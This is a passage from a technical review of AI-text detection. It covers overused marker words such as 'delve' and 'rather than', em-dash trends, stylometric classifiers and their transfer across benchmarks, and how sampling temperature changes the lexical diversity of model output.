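Finding the rare word is strong evidence of machine authorship, but 95% of the machine essays don't contain it, and its absence is almost no evidence either way. The longer list provides some evidence about every abstract, but a match is much weaker evidence, because about one in nine human abstracts also contains a word from the list. If the list or the text is long enough, a match becomes meaningless. In 2022, for example, 92% of full biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the 251 markers that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries.

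Even the ratio of 98 is an average over all human writers and subjects, and a person writing about medieval weaving will probably mention a tapestry. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) describes a study in which business papers used the marker terms more before language models than papers in most other fields did afterwards.

Several markers together are better evidence than one. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that in 2022, 1.3% of papers with "delve" also had "underscore", compared with 59.3% in 2024. Multiplying the ratios for separate words could overstate the evidence if people who like one ornate word tend to like others. The two words were almost uncorrelated in the 2022 papers, which suggests this is a small problem for that pair.

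A language model can also write a long text without using any of the markers as ordinary vocabulary. According to the study of Korean abstracts, an AI agent wrote all 24,846 words of the paper's own English text. At the rate the study measured for models, that text should contain about 145 occurrences of the 33 markers. It contains 37, all of them where the paper is discussing the words themselves.

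### Why models prefer these words

Models' overuse of certain words, like AI style generally, most likely comes from the later stages of training. In one common method, preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and developers train the model towards the preferred one. If the raters favour a word even slightly, training can turn that preference into a strong habit.

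*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on the phrase "rather than". It found that raters in open preference datasets favoured answers containing the phrase, as did open reward models, which score answers during training. Models also used the phrase more when instructed to be honest. A writer can appear careful by saying what a claim is not, and a rater who sees one answer at a time won't notice how tiresome the habit becomes over a whole paper.

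But Zamaraeva and colleagues found that preference training did not make "rather than" more common in Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose training stages are public. They still suspect that preference data causes the overuse in commercial models, but outsiders can't inspect that data. Tülu is also a small model and wrote short papers, so it may be a poor guide to larger models.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) offers a different explanation for the em dash. Models learn from a great deal of Markdown, which marks headings and lists with plain symbols. When a user asks for ordinary prose, models drop the headings and lists but can keep the em dash because it is also normal punctuation. Em dash rates ranged from zero for Llama models to 6.97 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1. Llama's developers presumably used plenty of Markdown too, so differences in later training must explain much of that range.

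### How the markers have changed

"Delve" began to lose its value as a marker soon after researchers publicised it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word frequencies in 1.29 million preprint abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" started to fall in April 2024, just after widely read papers had identified such words as signs of ChatGPT use. "Significant", which attracted less attention, kept rising. They argue that authors were removing the publicised words. A new model was a less likely cause, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o until May and it would have taken longer to affect published abstracts. Gray adds that overall signs of model use kept growing through 2024.

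The list of overused words has also changed with new models. When Juzek and Ward switched to GPT-4o mini, "boasts" was no longer overused and "delve" was overused less, while "underscore" became more frequent.

In astronomy, Saad and Ting estimate that papers written with a language model's help used marker words at 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. Anyone who assumed a constant rate would mistake this decline for a fall in the use of models. Some words last longer, however. Saad and Ting picked 34 words that had become more common in astronomy papers in 2023 and 2024, and 32 of them were still at least 20% above their expected rate in 2025 and 2026.

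The more durable markers tend to be ordinary words that writers don't think to remove. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight" best distinguished engineering abstracts of 2025 from those of 2022. Words that models avoid can also be informative. Geng and Trotta found a steady decline in "is" and "are", and *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that "thus" and "hence" had become less common than expected in AI and statistics papers, and "thereby" more common.

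"Rather than" is one of the clearest recent markers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that it occurred 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language-technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times per 1,000 words in those from 2026. They also asked three OpenAI models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers.

| Source | Papers with "rather than", out of 200 | "Rather than" per 1,000 words | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words |
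|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2019 papers | 60 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6-sol | 200 | 1.98 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o did not use the phrase habitually, so a detector built on its output would have missed this marker. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used it in nearly every paper, though less often than the two newer GPT models.

Checking whether the phrase appears at all is already of little use for judging a single paper. Every GPT-6-sol paper contained it, compared with 30% of the 2019 originals, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3. In a sample of 200 real papers from 2026, 187 contained it, which lowers the ratio to 1.07. Some of those papers were probably written with help from a model, so the rate in unassisted papers is unknown.

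Punctuation has changed too. The survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc cites research, mostly from the GPT-3.5 period, that found fewer dashes in machine text than in human text. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints. About 4% contained an em dash through 2023, 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Acknowledgements and data statements, which authors have less reason to polish, showed almost no increase.

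Most assisted papers still seem to have no em dashes. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of biomedical Discussion sections in 2025 involved a language model. If the preprints were similar, at most 30% of the assisted sections (20.3 / 68) could have contained an em dash. Publishing systems can also remove em dashes. Czuma found that PubMed preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts.

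These habits have spread beyond research papers. Pew Research Center analysed almost half a million English web pages from the past five years and found that em dash use has doubled since 2023 and that Oxford commas are up 63% (The Next Web, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words, but it still appears less than once in 4,000 words.

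### Whether people have picked up the words

People may also be learning these words from models. Kobak et al. and Holzwarth et al. both cite Yakura et al. (2024) as evidence that models are influencing how people speak. Both teams think this effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing by models, but neither measured it.

The effect is even harder to isolate in writing, because word counts don't show whether an author has picked up "underscore" or pasted it in. Some people are also avoiding the words on purpose, which lowers the counts. Writing done under supervision after 2022 would be better evidence than published papers.

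If people do adopt the markers, estimates based on excess vocabulary will overstate how many texts had help from a model, and each marker will be weaker evidence about a single text. In the earlier example, if human use of the rare word doubled to two per million and models used it as often as before, the likelihood ratio for finding it would fall from 98 to 49.

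## Classifiers that combine the signals, and how they fare on new models and genres

Most machine texts lack any given marker word, and human and machine scores overlap on the other signals. A classifier combines many signals, so strong evidence from one can make up for weak evidence from another. It can correctly label more than 90% of texts that resemble its training data. Researchers disagree about how well it works on new generators and genres, and two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions.

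### How features become a score

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is the value of one feature, usually in standard deviations above or below the average. Each β is a weight. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights until machine texts tend to score near 1 and human texts near 0.

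Suppose a classifier has only two features, with a weight of 2 for lexical diversity, a weight of 1 for word entropy, and a β₀ of 0. An essay is 1.5 standard deviations above average on lexical diversity and 0.5 below average on entropy. The total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is 0.92. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the program labels the essay as machine-written. The 0.92 is a fair estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the essay only if the essay comes from a mixture of texts like the training data.

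Other classifiers can learn more complicated rules. Random forests and boosted trees (XGBoost is a common version) combine many short chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text has more than three paragraphs. They can learn that a feature matters only when another is high, but they are more likely to learn quirks of the training set. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between human and machine texts.

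### Finding out which features matter

The size of a feature's weight is a poor guide to its importance because features overlap. Permutation importance instead measures how much accuracy falls when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the texts. If accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, the feature's importance is 0.12. When two features carry much the same information, shuffling either one may barely reduce accuracy, even though losing both would reduce it substantially.

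SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) explains a classifier's score for a single text. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose the classifier's average score is 0.5. For one text, the score is 0.7 given only the paragraph count, 0.6 given only the compression ratio, and 0.9 given both. Paragraph count adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The compression ratio adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to 0.4, the difference between this text's score and the average score.

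Both methods describe what a particular classifier relies on. Another classifier with the same accuracy could rely on different features.

### The case for a stable signal

Shan and colleagues argue that machine text has a consistent "stylometric footprint". They trained a logistic regression classifier on 14 features, using texts by people and eight open models in five genres: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. In each of ten runs, they drew equal numbers of human and machine texts, trained on 80% and tested on the rest. Accuracy averaged 91.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

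They also trained a separate classifier for each model. The table pairs the smaller and larger model from each family, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 99.1% | 72B | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 98.2% | 27B | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 97.8% | 70B | 95.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 98.8% | 120B | 79.5% |

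The larger model was never easier to detect than the smaller one, and in the GPT-OSS family it was 19 points harder. Four pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that results from small models can make a method look better than it is.

Lexical diversity and entropy were the most dependable features. Shan and colleagues compared permutation importance across 14 conditions (all the data together, each genre and each model). Lexical diversity was among the top five features in every condition except GPT-OSS 120B, and entropy was among them in 12. Shuffling the lexical diversity values lowered the classifier's performance by 41 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B but not at all for GPT-OSS 120B, although both models come from the same developer.

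GPT-OSS 120B was easier to detect within a single genre. Accuracy averaged 90.2%, ranging from 84.2% for abstracts to 95.7% for stories, compared with 79.5% when one classifier covered all five genres. This model's writing evidently differs from human writing in different ways in each genre, so a single set of weights fits it poorly.

"Stable" also has a narrow meaning here. Shan and colleagues left out one model or genre at a time, retrained the classifier and compared the resulting rankings of features. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.92 when they left out a model and 0.83 when they left out a genre. But they tested each classifier on the models or genres that remained, so the results show that the same features stay useful after retraining, not how accurate an existing classifier would be on a model or genre it had never seen.

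In a smaller experiment with 2,500 texts from each of two commercial models, accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. Lexical diversity ranked first for Gemini but fourth for GPT-5.4 mini, behind the share of consonants, a readability score and the share of vowels. Something about the smaller experiments apparently lowers accuracy for any model, so these results don't show that commercial models are harder to detect. In the study's temperature test, which used 1,000 prompts, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 80.7% at the temperature that gave 97.8% in the main experiment. A shortage of training texts is unlikely to explain the drop, since a classifier with 14 features needs few examples.

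### Whether text length explains the result

Shan and colleagues measured lexical diversity with plain TTR, which is sensitive to text length. Their human Wikipedia and WikiHow texts were full web pages, while the prompts asked models for at least 250 words for Wikipedia and about 300 for WikiHow. They ran three checks for the effect of length.

In the first check, removing word count and sentence count from the features lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%. This is a weak test of whether the classifier relies on text length, because TTR, entropy and burstiness all change with length and together still provide some information about it.

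Removing the longest 10% of texts from each source left accuracy at 91.6%, so a few very long outputs cut off at a model's response limit did not produce the result. This check does little to rule out an effect from ordinary differences in length.

The best check for the effect of length was to divide the texts into four length groups and train a classifier within each. Accuracy was between 90.2% and 95.3%, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in every group. If machine texts had a higher TTR only because they were shorter, lexical diversity should have lost most of its value within these groups.

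Texts within each group still differ somewhat in length. In the earlier Heaps' law example, doubling a text's length lowers its TTR by 13%. A TTR of 0.50 would fall by 0.065, or about one standard deviation if the standard deviation is 0.06. Even if every machine text were at the short end of a twofold range and every human text at the long end, length would account for about half of the two-standard-deviation gap that Shan and colleagues found.

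In the shortest group, shuffling lexical diversity reduced accuracy from 93% to 48%, which is no better than guessing. This drop is puzzling because Shan and colleagues describe retraining the classifier after each shuffle, and a retrained classifier should have been able to use the other 13 features, including entropy. The figure probably overstates how much accuracy depends on lexical diversity alone.

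Together, the checks make it unlikely that length explains the whole difference, but they don't show how large the difference would be at equal length. Cutting every text to the same number of words, or replacing TTR with MATTR, would settle that. Machine text also scored higher on MATTR in the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected.

### The case against

Pudasaini and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 30 features and tested each on PAN and COLING, two of the benchmarks discussed earlier. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written) and recall (the share of machine texts that the program flags):

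F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 100 here. The last row of the table gives the F1 score for calling every text machine-written, calculated from the share of machine texts in each benchmark.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | COLING to PAN | COLING to COLING | PAN to COLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.3 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 67.2 |
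| Random forest | 95.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 74.9 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 82.8 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| Every text called machine-written | 78.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 77.1 |

Classifiers trained on PAN scored 95 to 97 on new texts from PAN but only 67 to 77 on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers had learned the peculiarities of one dataset instead of general signs of machine authorship. They report better transfer in the other direction, with classifiers trained on COLING doing about as well on PAN as on COLING itself.

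When scores are compared on the same test set, transfer from COLING to PAN was the worse of the two, although it had looked successful. Training on COLING instead of PAN lowered scores on PAN by 13 to 19 points. On COLING, the SVM did almost equally well whether it had trained on PAN or COLING, and logistic regression did slightly better after training on PAN. Much of the fall from 97 to 77 therefore comes from COLING being a harder test.

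The scores on COLING are also hardly better than a classifier would get by labelling every text machine-written. The best classifier there, a random forest trained on COLING itself, wrongly flagged about three quarters of the human texts. The drop on PAN is the clearest evidence that the classifiers fail to generalise.

Inconsistent feature values may have made the classifiers appear to transfer worse than they do. As noted earlier, the study seems to have calculated part-of-speech diversity differently for PAN (about 2.3) and COLING (about 12). This was the most important feature for the PAN classifier, according to SHAP. If the classifiers received those values, every COLING text would have been far outside the range they were trained on, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

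#### Different features on different benchmarks

The COLING classifier's most important features were the number of paragraphs and the compression ratio. Machine texts it classified correctly had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for human texts it classified correctly. Human texts it wrongly flagged as machine-written also had a median of one paragraph. A person who pastes an essay into a form that removes line breaks could be accused of using AI for that reason alone.

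Very short texts also led to errors. Human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written were most often 34 words long, and machine texts that were missed were most often 14 words long. Features such as sentence-length variation mean little in a text of one or two sentences.

Formatting alone can also change a verdict. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) tested several detection methods on Russian texts. In one case, removing the emphasis markers changed which lines the program treated as headings and which as prose, and the verdict went from confident machine authorship to human authorship.

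Pudasaini and colleagues argue that general signs of machine authorship would have ranked highly on both benchmarks. SHAP results don't establish this. If paragraph count separates human from machine text well in COLING, the classifier will rely on it and give less weight to a subtler signal that might also have worked elsewhere.

#### New generators and combined classifiers

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested two of their classifiers on text from three generators released after both benchmarks. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each classifier missed.

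| Generator | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

No generator was hard for both classifiers to detect. One often missed GPT-5.2 and the other often missed Gemini 3 Pro, which supports the view that they had learned different cues. But the test included no human texts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The random forest's low miss rates for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are less impressive given how many human texts it flagged in COLING.

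Combining classifiers greatly improved results on Ghostbuster, a third benchmark that was not used in training. The SVM trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0 alone and 94.6 when its output was combined with that of the other three classifiers. For the classifiers trained on COLING, the average rose from 78.6 to 87.1. Two thirds of the Ghostbuster texts are machine-written, so labeling every text machine-written would score 80, and only the combinations did better than that.

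Averaging four bad classifiers would not normally produce a good one, so at least some of the other three must have handled Ghostbuster much better than the SVM did. Pudasaini and colleagues chose the SVM because it scored highest on PAN. The features therefore contained a signal that carried over to new texts, but choosing the classifier by its score on familiar texts hid that signal.

### Ten-sentence encyclopedia entries

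*Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower study that shows the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar texts. The researchers asked six models to describe about 2,400 subjects in ten sentences each, and compared these descriptions with the openings of Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. They used boosted trees and about 3,000 features, mostly the frequencies of words, parts of speech and short sequences of either. No subject appeared in both the training and the test data.

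The classifier was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and at least as often for the other five models, even though the texts averaged little more than 200 words. A smaller set of 196 ready-made features, including TTR, still gave 94% accuracy for GPT-4.

SHAP analysis identified the features the GPT-4 classifier relied on. The Wikipedia texts had more proper names and numbers, while GPT-4 overused words such as "significant", "notable" and "despite". The density of names and numbers depends partly on content, so it may not help with a personal essay or a story. GPT-4 also used grammatical patterns at more uniform rates, perhaps because the Wikipedia texts had many authors.

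The classifier did fairly well on models it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on five models and tested it on the sixth, it caught 88.2% of the GPT-4 texts, 94.1% of the Llama 3 texts and over 99% of the texts from each of the others. Texts from the two most capable of the open and commercial models in the study were thus the hardest to detect, as were texts from the larger models in Shan and colleagues' data.

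New genres were much harder. For AuTexTification, a public benchmark, the same researchers trained new classifiers on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested them on reviews and news. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts, was 0.54 with the word and grammar frequencies and 0.48 with the ready-made features, compared with 0.66 for a simple baseline and 0.81 for the best entry. These results support Przystalski and colleagues' conclusion that stylometry works "at least for a well-defined text type", but not a broader claim.

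### Training on one source or on many

Much of the disagreement comes from what the classifiers were trained on. Shan and colleagues trained on all eight models and five genres, then tested on more texts from the same models and genres. Pudasaini and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another with different genres, generators and human writers, so a classifier could easily pass the first test and fail this one.

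El Attar and colleagues compared a linear SVM with Longformer on the same data. The SVM, which weights and adds 284 features much as logistic regression does, had a macro F1 of 0.832 on familiar genres and models. It still scored 0.811 on four new genres, with machine texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. Longformer, a neural classifier that takes the text itself as input, fell from 0.907 to 0.703.

Even with varied training data, the SVM could perform much worse on genres and model families absent from that data. Its average score was 0.903 when it was trained and tested on a single genre, but 0.800 when that genre was left out of the training. The score fell by 23 points for one set of very short stories and rose by one point for scientific writing. For models from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, the score was 0.881 when the classifier had trained on them and 0.527 when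 it had trained only on other families.

Using fewer features sometimes worked better. On the new genres, three measures of lexical richness alone scored 0.894, compared with 0.811 for all 284 features. On familiar texts, the same three measures scored 0.780, compared with 0.832 for the full set. This suggests that lexical richness remained a useful signal in new genres, while the classifier using all the features also learned patterns specific to its training data. Text length may have contributed to these results, because some measures of lexical richness depend on it.

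Adding more data has limits too. After the poor result on AuTexTification, one of the researchers and three others entered a detection contest with boosted trees trained on more than 560,000 texts collected from existing benchmarks (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025, *StylOch at PAN*). Their F1 was 0.911 on the ordinary test set but 0.823 in the final evaluation, which averaged results over several datasets and included disguised texts. In that evaluation, a baseline built on weighted word frequencies scored 0.827, and the winning entry scored 0.898.

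### A good ranking with a bad threshold

How well a classifier does on a new genre also depends on the measure. Suppose that in essays, human texts score between 0.1 and 0.3 and machine texts between 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. In legal writing, which is more formal, human texts score between 0.6 and 0.7 and machine texts between 0.8 and 0.9. Every machine text still scores higher than every human one, so the AUC is still 1, but the 0.5 threshold now flags every human text as machine-written.

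El Attar and colleagues found something similar when they tested their method on combinations of genre and model family, both missing from the training data. The table compares the averages from these tests with those for classifiers trained and tested on the same genre and model. Average recall is the share of texts correctly labelled, calculated separately for human and machine texts and then averaged.

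| Test | AUC | Average recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar genre and model | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.787 |
| New genre and new model family | 0.951 | 0.808 | 0.602 |

The classifier ranked unfamiliar texts almost as well as familiar ones, but its errors rose from about one text in 20 to one in five. Macro F1 makes the problem look worse. It was only 0.787 even on familiar texts, where average recall was 0.954, because it also falls when one class is much smaller than the other. A few errors in the large class can then make up much of what the classifier assigns to the small one.

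The Longformer results show the same pattern. On the new genres, the model ranked texts about as well as the SVM did, with an AUC of 0.892 compared with 0.883, but its macro F1 was much lower because more texts fell on the wrong side of its threshold.

Pudasaini and colleagues report F1 but not AUC for PAN and COLING when the training and test benchmarks differ. Their results therefore don't show how much of the failure came from bad ranking and how much from a bad threshold. A bad threshold is easier to fix, because someone with enough known human-written texts of the right genre can see where those texts score and move the threshold. Without such texts, a high AUC is little help in judging a single essay.

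### Which human texts the classifier has seen

A change in the human texts can reduce a classifier's accuracy as much as a new generator can. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* describes a test with RoBERTa, a neural language model that the researchers trained further to recognise machine text, using examples from a mixture of generation settings. It was at least 95% accurate on every setting. When the researchers replaced the human-written news articles in the test data, which came from the BBC, with articles from CCNews, a collection of news pages from across the web, average accuracy fell to 72%.

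The generator was the same, and the new human texts were still news. If half of the test texts were human and the classifier caught the machine texts as well as before, it misclassified roughly half of the new human articles. The researchers conclude that the classifier was mostly overfitting to its human training data. News made up only about a tenth of that data, which may have made the classifier especially fragile. Still, the result shows that replacing counted features with a neural network does not remove the problem.

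The weakness comes partly from how researchers build their datasets. Human texts usually come from websites and archives, and machine texts from a program the researchers run. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers and found that most used whatever human texts were available, without controlling the task or writing conditions. In Kirichenko's own collection of 1,882 Russian documents, a classifier that knew only the source of each document had a median AUC of 1.0. This doesn't prove that other classifiers rely on the source, but any trace of it, such as a website's paragraph style, could distinguish the texts as well as a real sign of authorship.

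Matching the human and machine texts more closely reduces the risk. Przystalski and colleagues matched the subject and the number of sentences, and El Attar and colleagues had models continue human texts from their first 30 words. Shan and colleagues matched topics but compared full web pages with answers to a prompt, so some of their 91.7% could reflect the difference between the two kinds of document. Their result would be stronger if the classifier, without retraining, also recognised human articles and stories from sources outside its training data.

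## What temperature and other sampling settings do to the signals

The vocabulary of a language model's text also depends on the sampling settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In one experiment with a base model, raising the temperature changed the texts from far less lexically diverse than human writing to more diverse than human writing. The effects have been much smaller in instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chat assistants.

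### How the settings work

The program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature (T) of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 1.3, the probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. A temperature of 1 leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable word.

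An example with only three words understates the effect, because a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 one word has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 unlikely words share the remaining 0.1 equally. The combined probability of the unlikely words is below 0.1% at T = 0.7, 3% at 0.9, 10% at 1.0, 24% at 1.1 and 61% at 1.3. Near T = 1, a small increase in temperature can therefore add many more rare words to a text, and most of them will be new types.

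Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the third word in the first example could never appear at T = 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens already in the text.

### A base model on both sides of the human average

The largest set of measurements comes from *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. The researchers had the base version of Llama 3.2 3B write a counterpart to each of 2,000 human-written English texts from 11 genres under 37 settings. They used the instruction-tuned version only as part of two detectors.

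The table gives the results for temperature. MTLD is the average number of words before the TTR falls below 0.72, so a higher value means more diversity. Simpson's index is the chance that two randomly drawn tokens match, so a lower value means more diversity.

| Source | MTLD | Simpson's index × 100 | Share of types used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 94.6 | 0.66 | 34.9% |
| T = 0.5 | 28.2 | 0.96 | 30.6% |
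| T = 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.87 | 32.6% |
| T = 0.9 | 70.2 | 0.73 | 36.1% |
| T = 1.0 | 121.4 | 0.57 | 38.1% |
| T = 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.22 | 38.9% |
| T = 1.3 | 15,264.9 | 0.02 | 32.5% |

The difference in MTLD between this model's texts and human texts reverses between 0.9 and 1.0, which are both ordinary settings. A test that treated low diversity as a sign of machine authorship would be right on average about this model's texts at 0.9 and wrong at 1.0. Existing detectors can also become much less accurate when the sampling settings differ from those their makers expected.

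The values above T = 1 need more caution because the researchers describe the output as often nonsensical, and a program that counts types treats each garbled string as a new word. At T = 1.1, the average MTLD also exceeds the average text length of 384 tokens. This can happen because MTLD extrapolates when a text ends before its TTR has fallen to 0.72. A 400-word text with a TTR of 0.95 counts as only (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.18, of a segment, so its MTLD is 2,240.

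A few texts like that would raise the average a great deal, so the typical text at T = 1.1 was probably much less than seven times as diverse as a human one, though the study reports neither medians nor standard deviations. Some garbled texts at T = 1.0 could also explain part of the rise from 70 to 121. But Simpson's index can't grow without limit in this way, and it reverses between the same two temperatures.

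The last two columns probably describe all the texts from each source pooled together. A single text of 443 tokens, the average length at T = 1.3, could not score below 1/443 (0.23 on the table's scale) under the study's definition of Simpson's index. The table's share of types used once is also low for single texts of this length, since it was 71% in the 165-word *Alice* passage discussed earlier. Pooling may be why the measures disagree at T = 0.9, where MTLD is below the human value but the share of types used once is above it.

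The other settings also affected MTLD. Raising top-p from 0.3 to 0.95 increased it from 24 to 84, and raising top-k from 10 to 1,000 increased it from 51 to 103. The mildest repetition penalty raised it to 428, more than four times the human value.

At T = 1, this model's lexical diversity is above the human average, perhaps because, with only 3 billion parameters, it gives unlikely words slightly too much probability. Lowering the temperature brings diversity down to the human average and then below it. Whether the model's text is more or less diverse than human text depends on whether the excess probability or the lower temperature has the larger effect, so for this model, neither high nor low lexical diversity is a consistent sign of machine authorship.

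### Smaller effects in instruction-tuned models

Early ChatGPT models reacted much less to temperature. In *Beware of Words*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 500 essay topics and questions, and GPT-4 the 175 essay topics that came from the *New York Times*. They raised the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. They excluded the output from 1.4 upwards because it contained many invalid words, such as "fulfilievedg". Below 1.4, MATTR and MTLD rose only slightly.

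Top-p had almost no effect on either model. The presence penalty, an OpenAI repetition penalty that is the same size however often a word has appeared, raised lexical diversity steadily across its range. Both models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it varied each setting separately across the full range OpenAI allowed.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) covered models from more companies, including several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The models continued the openings of 500 English and 676 Czech texts, once at T = 0 and once at T = 1. MATTR, with a window of 100 words, was the same or higher at T = 1 in every case except DeepSeek in Czech. Several Claude models were close to the human texts at both temperatures.

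The direction of the effect is therefore consistent, but the effect doesn't extend to style in general. The same team's *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found no systematic effect of temperature on Biber's dimensions. Texts generated by one model at the two temperatures usually had similar profiles.

The clearest exception was the version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text without a chat format. Its English style was very close to that of the human texts at T = 1 but among the furthest from it at T = 0. This version had also been instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that temperature will have little effect.

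In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, questions about COVID-19 treatments and found only minor changes in TTR between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. Answer length also hardly changed, at about 151 tokens, so differences in length did not obscure a change in TTR.

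Average entropy in the same answers rose from 6.341 to 6.369. Salari and colleagues describe this as the model's uncertainty about its next token, but 6.3 bits would be equivalent to about 80 equally likely choices at every step, which is implausible for a chat model. The figure looks more like the word entropy of the finished answers, which could be at most 7.2 bits for 151 tokens. If so, temperature barely affected how evenly tokens were spread over types.

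#### Accuracy at three temperatures

Shan and colleagues tested whether temperature affects the accuracy of their 14-feature classifier. They had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answer the same 1,000 prompts at three temperatures, with top-p fixed.

| Temperature | Accuracy | Rank of lexical diversity | Rank of word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82.2% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 80.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 79.5% | 1 | 5 |

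Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, and lexical diversity remained the most important feature throughout. Some of the decline may be due to chance. If the researchers used equal numbers of human and machine texts, as in their main experiment, each test set had about 400 texts, and random variation would typically shift a single test's accuracy by two points. Averaging ten tests reduces this variation, but all ten drew on the same 1,000 machine texts.

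In the study's main experiment, accuracy on the same generator's text was 97.8% at T = 0.7. That is 17 points higher than in this test, a gap about six times as large as the 2.7-point effect of temperature. Shan and colleagues say the two accuracies are not directly comparable because this test used fewer prompts, and they use it only to compare temperatures. But whatever lowered the accuracy could also have weakened or strengthened the effect of temperature, so the 2.7 points may not apply to the main data.

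The separate feature rankings suggest that Shan and colleagues trained a new classifier for each temperature. If so, the result doesn't show that the signal kept its direction, because a classifier could treat high diversity as a sign of machine authorship at one temperature and low diversity as a sign of it at another. Even the base model's texts might be easy to classify at both T = 0.5 and T = 1.1 with a separate classifier for each. A stricter test would be to train the classifier at one temperature and apply it unchanged at the others.

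### Why the results differ

In the base model, MTLD rose from 28 to 121 between T = 0.5 and T = 1.0. The studies of instruction-tuned models also covered this range, so the range of temperatures is not the main reason their results differ from the base model's.

The choice of measure exaggerates the contrast but doesn't fully explain it. A fourfold rise in MTLD corresponds to a smaller relative change in TTR. Under Heaps' law with β = 0.8, the value used earlier for short English texts, the TTR of a 50-word stretch would rise from about 0.64 to 0.86. That increase is still more than five times the standard deviation that Kendro and colleagues found among human essays. Martínez and colleagues also used MTLD but saw only a small rise.

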